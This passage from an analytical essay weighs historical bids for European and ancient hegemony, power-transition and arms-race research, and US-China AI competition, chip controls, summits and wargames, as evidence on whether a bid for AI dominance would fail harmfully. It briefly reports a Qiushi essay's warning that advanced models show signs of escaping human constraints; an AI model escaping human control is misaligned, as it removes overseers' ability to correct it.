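The six European bidders are usually Charles V, Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, imperial Germany and Hitler. *The Past and Future of War* names the last five as seekers of hegemony. Prospect's *The 500 year war*, a review of a book by the historian Brendan Simms, describes a similar line from Charles V to Hitler and adds Stalin.

Six failures in six attempts give a success rate of zero, but so short a record cannot show that success is impossible. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, deals with this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

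chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no cases to count, the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance of success, because it starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. The six European bids, which all failed, lower the estimate to (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 1 in 8. Adding the successes of Rome and the Chinese state of Qin, which conquered its last rival in 221 BC, raises it to (2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 3 in 10.

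| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six European bids | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| The six and Stalin | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| The six, with Charles V as a success | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| The six, Rome and Qin | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| The six, Rome, Qin, Assyria and the Mauryan Empire in India | 4 | 6 | 42% |

Charles V is a doubtful case. His family's wars with France ended in a century of Habsburg supremacy, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, but he never subdued France or the Ottoman Empire, and he divided his lands when he abdicated. Qin is also doubtful because its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after the conquest. The Han dynasty soon restored the empire, but China later spent centuries divided, so Oxford University Press is wrong to describe Chinese unity as unbroken since 221 BC. Qin's form of government outlived the dynasty,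 but that may not be enough for someone who wants a guardian to be permanent.

The estimates are also less precise than they look. Under the rule's assumptions, six failures leave a 5 per cent chance that the true success rate is above 35 per cent. A common variant adds only half a success and half a failure, and gives 1 in 14 instead of 1 in 8. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

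The rule also assumes that the cases were independent and had the same chance of success, which is not true here. Germany made two of the six bids within thirty years, and Britain helped to defeat most of the six. Six failures against overlapping coalitions are weaker evidence than six failures on different continents would be. Still, every estimate in the table is well below the 40 per cent chance of success in the earlier worked example, except the last, which is only slightly above it.

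### Power transitions and war

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison counted rivalries instead of bids. His project found 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Allison calls the danger of war in such rivalries "Thucydides's Trap". The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The project's researchers tried to include every case since 1500 and used standard histories to identify them. They acknowledge there is no agreed measure of national power.

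Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project point out that it never formally defines "rising" or "ruling" power, and that it uses a single reference work to settle disagreements between historians. MacDougall (2017), in a review of Allison's book *Destined for War*, notes that the project counted 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014 and 12 in 16 from 2015. The book then replaced one peaceful case with another. The project's website listed 14 more possible cases, half of which had led to war. Including them all would make 19 wars in 30 cases and lower the rate from 75 to 63 per cent.

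Even a complete list would not show that transitions cause war, because it would contain no rivalries without a transition for comparison. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95 per cent of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Any rivalry that lasted decades in that period was likely to include a war, and at least four of Allison's 12 wars come from those two centuries.

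Other features of the cases may explain the result equally well as a transition. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same 16 cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. The difference is suggestive, but a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight if alliances made no difference.

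In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Levy agrees with the political scientist Steve Chan that power transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but says they could still make it much more likely. He also describes an unresolved dispute about timing. A. F. K. Organski, the founder of power transition theory, expected the rising state to attack before it overtook its rival, but later concluded with Jacek Kugler that it attacked afterwards. More recent work finds that the danger grows until the rising state overtakes its rival, then falls. If that is right, a bid that stalls when the two sides are nearly equal in power could leave them at the most dangerous point for years.

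Allison's 75 per cent figure is sometimes useful as a warning, but it does not measure how often bids for dominance fail. Several of the rising powers he counts, such as the United States around 1900, overtook a rival peacefully and did not try to rule it.

### Arms races and war

Since a failed bid may leave an arms buildup behind, the harm it does later depends partly on whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He measured arms races by combining the growth rates of the two sides' military spending. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

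Those numbers overstate the link between military buildups and war. Erich Weede objected that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in the two world wars separately, so two events supplied most of his wars. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with fewer duplicates and a different test for a buildup, which required both states to increase military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a buildup ended in war, and about three-quarters of the wars began without one.

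Susan Sample compared the competing measures in 1997 and found that mutual buildups made disputes more likely to escalate, though not in the nuclear age. But all these studies started with disputes, so they left out arms races that led to none and could not show whether arming causes disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

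Governments also arm because they already expect to fight, and counting cases cannot fully separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the weapons. The studies give reason to treat an arms buildup as a source of later danger. But Wallace's roughly twentyfold difference also reflects much of the hostility that led to the buildup, so using it to estimate the damage from a failed bid would greatly exaggerate that damage.

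### What followed six failures

No study in this literature sorts failed bids by what they left behind. A rough classification of the six European cases might look like this:

| Bid | Settlement | What followed | Later order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles V | 1555–59 | Peace between France and Spain and a long lull in Germany, but civil war in France and revolt in the Netherlands | Mixed |
| Philip II | 1598–1609 | A short lull, then the Thirty Years' War from 1618 | More dangerous |
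| Louis XIV | 1713–14 | Smaller wars, but no general European war for about 25 years | More stable |
| Napoleon | 1815 | No war between great powers until the 1850s | More stable |
| Imperial Germany | 1919 | A second world war after 20 years | More dangerous |
| Hitler | 1945 | Cold War, but no third world war | More stable |

On this count, three failures led to a more stable order, two to a more dangerous one, and one had mixed results. The entry for 1945 is the most debatable. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely for fear that Germany would build one first, so Hitler's bid helped bring nuclear weapons into the world. Its aftermath was the safest of the six in terms of wars between great powers, but probably the worst in terms of existential risk.

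Two of the six failed bids had dangerous aftermaths, so by the rule of succession the chance that the next failure would have one is 3 in 8. If the cases of Charles V and Hitler also count as dangerous, the chance is 5 in 8. Multiplying these figures by the 7-in-8 chance of failure from the European record gives a range of 33 to 55 per cent for f, the probability of a harmful failure. This range is very crude. It is based on comparing the years after each bid with the years before, rather than with what would have happened without the bid, and it leaves out the millions of people who died while the bids were failing.

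The stable settlements followed complete victories, which a stalled AI project would lack. In 1815 the victors had defeated Napoleon completely and could design a new order. The Mariners' Museum's *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (2024) explains that they wanted above all to prevent another war as devastating as the last one. So they made each of five great powers, including France, strong enough to defend itself. In 1945 the victors occupied Germany and replaced its government.

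If an AI project stops making progress, there is no victor and no peace conference. The bidder's government is still in office, and its rivals still have their weapons. The bidder's position is more like that of Spain after Philip II, exhausted but undefeated, than that of France after Waterloo. But a stalled project might have killed no one, so the two sides might have less to forgive.

### How far the old cases apply

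Levy (2017) reports in *War and Peace* that great powers fought each other about once a decade on average over the past five centuries, but only three times in the twentieth century and arguably not at all since 1945. If such wars still came at random, once a decade on average, the chance of going eighty years without one would be about 1 in 3,000. They had already become rarer, but even at one every 25 years the chance would be about 1 in 25. Something has probably changed how great powers compete, and nuclear deterrence is an obvious candidate.

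MacDougall asks whether cases from before the nuclear age should then count at all. They should probably count for less, but how much less depends on the outcome being predicted. Nuclear weapons make a great power harder to conquer and more dangerous to stop by force. A bid today is therefore less likely than Napoleon's to end in an empire or an all-out war and more likely to stall, which is the outcome past cases are least useful for predicting.

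AI could make bids for dominance more likely to succeed. European bids failed partly because other states had time to form alliances and copy the leader's methods. A sudden jump in AI capability might leave no time for either. Kaufman and colleagues found that empires grew larger and more stable when rulers developed better ways to administer them and send messages, and AI might help with both. If it did, the ancient record would be a better guide than the European one. But if rivals can copy or steal the technology quickly, the European record becomes more relevant again.

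The records are incomplete. Historians remember famous bids such as Napoleon's, but nobody has a list of kings who planned to dominate their neighbours and gave up after a bad harvest. If there were two abandoned bids for each of the six famous ones, the rule of succession would put the chance of success at 1 in 20. Most of the abandoned bids would have done little damage, so the share of failures that were harmful would also fall. Some successful bids are overlooked too. For example, people tend to think of China as a country, not as the result of one state conquering six others.

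The last objection is that Louis XIV and Hitler were not trying to protect anyone, and a benevolent bidder might meet less resistance. History gives this only limited support. The historian John Lynch, quoted by the Belfer Center, thought Charles V's lands were so extensive that they provoked resentment whether or not he wanted a universal empire. In the 1620s the Habsburg general Albrecht von Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as purely defensive. But King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden saw growing Habsburg power on the Baltic as a threat, and invaded Germany in 1630.

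Good conduct may matter more after a bid has succeeded. Oxford University Press attributes the durability of Chinese dominance in East Asia partly to restraint. With a few exceptions, Chinese rulers did not try to conquer Japan, Korea or Vietnam, but exchanged gifts for tribute and let them govern themselves. A protector could copy this restraint only up to a point. The Chinese emperors could leave their neighbours alone because those neighbours were unlikely to build anything that could destroy China.

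## Observation: the present competition over AI between the United States and China

The United States and China are competing for an advantage in AI, and American officials often describe this as a race for dominance. But neither government has announced a bid for protective dominance. A country can lead the world in AI, as in aircraft or medicines, while leaving its rivals able to defend themselves. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that a lasting win would mean conquering the competitor, permanently destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They add that American policymakers who want that should say so publicly.

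### Proposals for a commanding lead

Three American proposals from 2024 come closest to a bid. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the government would be running the leading AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but find a gap in the plan. The United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

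Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the source of the "entente strategy" described earlier, followed in October. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. His strategy would be a bid by a coalition of democracies, although he wanted most opponents to join willingly and was thinking more about autocracy than about catastrophes in general.

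In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise, asked Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It wanted AI companies to get long-term government contracts and top priority in obtaining supplies. This is the most official of the three proposals and the least like a protective bid, because the commission didn't explain what the United States would do with the technology. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project, but that programme's purpose is to connect the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research.

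### What Washington says and does

Official language has become more ambitious since then. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from other officials. Vice President J. D. Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI controlled by China). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

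Hegseth's remark is the most worrying of these, because he accepts a greater risk of losing control in return for speed. But the Action Plan describes dominance as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This goal does not include stopping other countries from building AI.

American conduct fits the modest reading better than the ambitious one. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China. In early 2026 the Pentagon also labelled Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. A state making a serious bid for dominance would probably want that company to take part.

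A lead in AI models is also slow to become a lead in weapons. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that an American model can need more than twelve months of certification before the armed forces may use it for classified work. He cites reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran used a model about 20 months old. If the American lead is shorter than the certification period, China could have an equally good model before American forces may use theirs. The military could shorten certification in an emergency, but only by testing less.

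Some American companies have begun to talk about slowing down. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that by September 2026 Amodei was promoting the phrase "pace the frontier" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. The column calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, was asking in August for policies that "slow geopolitical rivals".

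On 29 September, Trump and leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments about AI in general. Promises by American companies might reduce the chance that an American project loses control of its AI, but they give China no assurance about how the United States would use an AI that worked.

### Chip controls and China's answers

The American policy that most resembles part of a bid is the attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and very few companies can make the necessary chips or the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell either to China. The stated aim was to hinder Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance, but three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United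 States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Each government has since taken several further steps.

| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| October 2022: licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | December 2022 to August 2023: a complaint to the World Trade Organization, a ban on some uses of chips from the American company Micron, and export licences for gallium and germanium |
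| 17 October 2023: limits on slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | 20 October 2023: export licences for graphite |
| 2 December 2024: limits on high-speed memory and a blacklist of 140 more companies | 3 December 2024: a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| September 2025: wider restrictions covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | October 2025: licences for many foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths |
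| December 2025: permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government | Early 2026: a requirement that Chinese companies get approval before buying it |

The timing of China's action in December 2024 leaves little doubt about what it was responding to. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 were more serious because motors, missiles and chip factories all need these metals. The rules also copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made in third countries, and they applied special scrutiny to advanced chips and military AI. The two countries were also in a tariff war, so AI policy was only part of the cause. Both governments suspended their newest restrictions in November 2025, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an extension of the truce among the results of a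 summit in September 2026.

The United States tightened its controls again two months later. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. On 15 November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule against this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences for the chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

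### Did the controls preserve a lead?

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since the controls began. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 per cent on a popular ranking of chatbots in January 2024, and by less than 2 per cent in February 2025. Using a combined measure of many tests, the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. Graylin puts the gap at 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 months, but gives no source for either figure.

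Chinese writers see the same trend. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a survey of world AI by Zhou Li, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison after its release in July 2026. Such rankings cover only released models, so they miss any stronger systems that companies keep private, and those would matter most in a bid for dominance.

Graylin argues that the US chip export controls have backfired. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to buy worse Chinese ones. The controls turned these companies into reliable customers for Chinese suppliers, and developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu now adapt their models to run on Chinese chips. The state has paid for much of the effort. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first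 two funds combined.

But the first of those funds dates from 2014, and China announced its goal of making most of its own chips in 2015. The controls sped up an existing policy, though nobody knows by how much. Graylin concedes that the controls limited Chinese chipmakers in the short term and that Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

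The narrowing gap between American and Chinese models is weaker evidence against the export controls than it seems. DeepSeek trained the model behind its success in January 2025 on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023, so its success is little evidence of how well the stricter rules work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Copying from American models may also explain some of China's progress. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to train their own. Graylin replies that all the leading companies learn from each other's models this way and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China.

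Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI can't show whether the chip controls preserved or shortened the American lead, because that depends on how far behind China would be without them. If the gap is now five months and China would have caught up completely had it been free to buy chips, the controls preserved the whole remaining lead, even though the lead shrank while they were in force. If China would instead be eight months behind without the controls because its companies still depended on Nvidia, the controls shortened the lead by three months. The controls most likely preserved some of the lead in computing power, which is easier to restrict than ideas, and did less for the lead in models.

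When the United States eased its restrictions and allowed sales of the H200 chip, Chinese companies bought very few, partly because their own government discouraged them. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chip industry. This is the part of the history most relevant to a failed bid, because it shows that restrictions lasting a few years can set off a response that outlasts them. A separate Chinese chip industry could also do harm later, because a treaty limiting dangerous AI would be easier to enforce if a few friendly countries made all the advanced chips.

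### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concluded that people connected with the United States had almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to get lighter regulation and more government support if the public believes the story. Some of them probably believe it too.

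China's official targets mostly concern the use of AI. A national plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Graylin compares the Americans to hunters chasing a stag (superintelligence) and the Chinese to hunters catching hares (uses of AI in factories and hospitals). Leading Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can copy them. A government seeking sole control of the technology would probably not allow that for long.

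The evidence about Chinese companies is less reassuring. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but are not yet thinking much beyond it. That could change quickly, and the state can direct these companies when it believes important national interests are at stake.

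China may also be holding back only because it lacks the chips. Its companies spend far less on data centres than American ones, which Graylin says have committed more than $800 billion a year. If China cannot win a race, it has reason to deny that there is one. Its official interest in using AI in factories and hospitals may prove to be a temporary strategy if Chinese chips become good enough. Nobody can rule out a secret programme either, although Katzke and Futerman's argument that the necessary data centres would be hard to hide also applies to China.

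The Chinese government's view of the danger is changing, too. In September 2026 it dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column. The same month it published a new version of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk. Nicolas Miailhe, who leads an international AI safety group, praised the framework in 张's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview with a Shanghai news site. He also said that slowing the race would require the two countries to agree on what neither should do, since nobody has much reason to slow down alone.

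In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, it says, AI might develop unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI leaves less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

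A government that believed this would have a reason to avoid racing carelessly, and perhaps to stop others from doing so. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. It suggests building trust through easy projects, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring, before attempting anything harder.

The essay is also the clearest Chinese statement that AI policy has damaged trust. It accuses "certain countries" of imposing round after round of export controls, splitting the industry and forming exclusive clubs. It argues that these actions keep eroding trust between the great powers and have made it difficult to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. China wants the controls lifted, so it has an interest in blaming them. Still, the essay complains about exclusion from a technology and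 does not accuse the United States of preparing to rule the world. China could react much more strongly to something it recognised as a bid for dominance.

### Talks between the two governments

Relations between the two leaders improved during 2026. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the two sides' planned talks as their first on AI since Trump returned to office.

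Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's list of results includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that China calls the talks the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Searching American documents for the word "superintelligence" to find evidence of a bid would therefore now return a great deal of unrelated material.

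At their next meeting, in November, the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations, a difference that could be large in practice. The short Chinese record of the meeting does not make clear which description is correct. The November promise extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it was complying.

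The same meeting showed the limits of the thaw. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new chip rule to test the relationship. In July, Asia Times found several Chinese commentators who were suspicious even of the talks, believing that Washington wanted to talk because it was losing.

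The talks are still evidence that competition over AI need not destroy cooperation. The two governments set up a channel for AI emergencies despite four years of chip controls. Such a channel would be most valuable after a failed bid, when each side would need to know whether the other had really stopped. But governments can close a channel overnight, and this one has not yet been through a crisis.

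### Hostility with other causes

Much of the ill feeling between the two countries has little to do with AI. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, China cut off several military talks because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to the island. Heritage Foundation (2026) expected Taiwan to remain a central dispute at the September summit, with an arms package worth more than $14 billion still pending White House approval.

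Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists some of the quarrels between the two countries in a single month. The United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces, and several refineries for buying Iranian oil. Prosecutors charged the mayor of a Californian city with acting as a Chinese agent. Only one item concerned AI, a memo in which the White House accused Chinese organisations of stealing American models on an "industrial scale".

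China's nuclear buildup began before the chip controls, and the American missile shield, Golden Dome, also did not originate in the AI competition. The competition has more plausibly sped up the military use of AI, since officials such as Hegseth explicitly justify haste by pointing to the race. But the war in Ukraine has also pushed armies to adopt AI faster by showing what drones can do.

Of the four kinds of damage a failed bid might leave, the clearest so far are a loss of trust over technology and some harm to the rules of trade. Both came from a policy that aimed at a large lead and stopped well short of dominance. They are small compared with the damage in the earlier worked example, where a failed bid made existential catastrophe several times as likely for twenty years. This is mild evidence that rivals respond in proportion to what they believe is happening, but it gives little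 indication of how China would behave if it came to believe its independence was at stake.

The two kinds of hostility are hardest to separate over Taiwan. The dispute over its status is decades older than modern AI, but the island also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war. If China thought those chips were about to give the United States a decisive advantage, it would have a new reason to blockade or attack the island. If war followed, historians might be unable to tell whether it had been about Taiwan or about AI.

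## Exercises, expert assessments and forecasts

No government has yet had to respond to an AI project that it thought was about to make a rival unchallengeable. The nearest substitutes for a real case are role-playing exercises, expert judgements and numerical forecasts.

### Two Moonshots

The research organisation RAND runs the Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play senior American officials in a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser,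 and the participants recommend a course of action to the president.

In this scenario the United States must respond to someone else's crash programme, whereas American writers usually imagine the United States making the bid. Participants' responses depended largely on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if officials had to bypass normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants often favoured investing more, loosening energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

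Much of this amounts to joining the race. The participants were responding to an intention, and had to judge for themselves whether a twelve-month timetable was plausible. If the Chinese programme had later stalled, the new American power stations and the closer ties between AI companies and the intelligence agencies would have remained.

Each run ended with a recommendation, so none could end in war or stalemate, and the exercise can't be used to estimate how often either would happen. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in the whole series, each lasting two hours. That is enough time to learn what people consider first, but real officials would have months to change their minds or persuade each other to do something worse.

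An exercise that went further would have to include the use of force. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends holding one to work out at what point, and by what means, Washington might try to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. These proposals suggest that some American strategists see resisting a rival's AGI as a practical question of timing and method.

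### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI among four or more governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races repeatedly destabilised the world, international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align.

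These patterns agree with the theory of conflict, but the game is not an independent test of it. Its designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI as well as explore possible futures. They also start the players in conditions that resemble a race, so the game cannot show how often governments would choose to race.

Small choices in the rules of any such game can also determine how it ends. Suppose a designer gives a country that has fallen far behind a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each turn. Over ten turns, the chance of war is 40 per cent. At 2 per cent per turn, it is 18 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, and the players may never learn that someone had to choose one. Similarly, if every investment in research eventually produces a breakthrough, no bid will stall because progress has levelled off.

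Playing more games does not solve this problem. If about half of 43 games ended in disaster, we could be fairly confident that the true rate for that game was between 35 and 65 per cent, but the real-world rate could still be 2 or 90 per cent. Games are more useful for discovering moves that their designers did not expect and for showing officials how little time they might have.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

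Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt a state into preventive war. They take rapid technical progress as given and consider only its political effects. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from RAND's version of the study:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including how large, sudden and lasting it would be
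- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

A state is most likely to attack when its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, quickly and for good, and believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. As in Fearon's theory, a slow shift in power would be less dangerous than a sudden one. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the danger look worse, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a threat they cannot see clearly.

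Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A plausible reason is that the state with the monopoly has the best weapons and the most to lose if others catch up.

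The second finding implies that a protective bidder that reached AGI first without becoming dominant would be in the position the study describes as most dangerous, watching its lead shrink while it still had the means to act. The United States let its atomic monopoly end without a war, but it had no reliable way to preserve that monopoly.

The low overall estimate is also compatible with a high risk of war once a bid is under way. Suppose that a serious bid has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would lead to war 30 per cent of the time, and that the chance of a war over AI is otherwise 1 per cent. The overall chance of war is then only about 2.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but a bid for dominance would tend to create the beliefs that raise the risk of war in the RAND framework.

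A government might form those beliefs about a project that was never a bid for dominance. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a program that plays a board game could prompt that conclusion, a private laboratory that announced superintelligence would have difficulty persuading the Chinese government that the US government was not involved.

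RAND proposes making attacks less attractive by building data centres that are dispersed, protected and able to replace one another. This should deter a rival tempted by an easy target. But such data centres would also make a real bid for dominance harder to stop, so a suspicious rival might take their construction as a sign that one was coming.

### Analysts who expect a crisis

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published five papers that disagree about almost all of this. One of the gloomiest assessments comes from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that current methods of developing AI will lead by default to an international crisis or worse (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*).

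Brundage describes two ways a war could start. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it believes a rival will soon have AI that could neutralise the first state's nuclear deterrent. He doubts that the Cold War's habits of restraint would help much, because the superpowers needed many years to develop them and the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

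Hendrycks and colleagues are even more confident that rivals would act, since their deterrence proposal relies on states being willing to sabotage each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports part of this view with a mathematical model of the race in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. However, shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation in the model.

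These analysts disagree with Burdette and Demelash less than it seems, because sabotage and war are different events. A rival that corrupts training data or cuts the power to a data centre is resisting the bid, but it has not started a war in the sense most people mean. Sabotage could be common even if war is rare, in which case a bid would be more likely to end in harmful failure than in immediate catastrophe.

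### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

All of these assessments depend on how likely a bid is to succeed, and a bid against a nuclear power can succeed only if AI removes the threat of retaliation. James Fearon doubts that AI could cause the sudden shift in power that his own theory of preventive war depends on. In a paper in the same collection as Brundage's, he considers the two ways to escape retaliation, which are destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons first or stopping them after launch.

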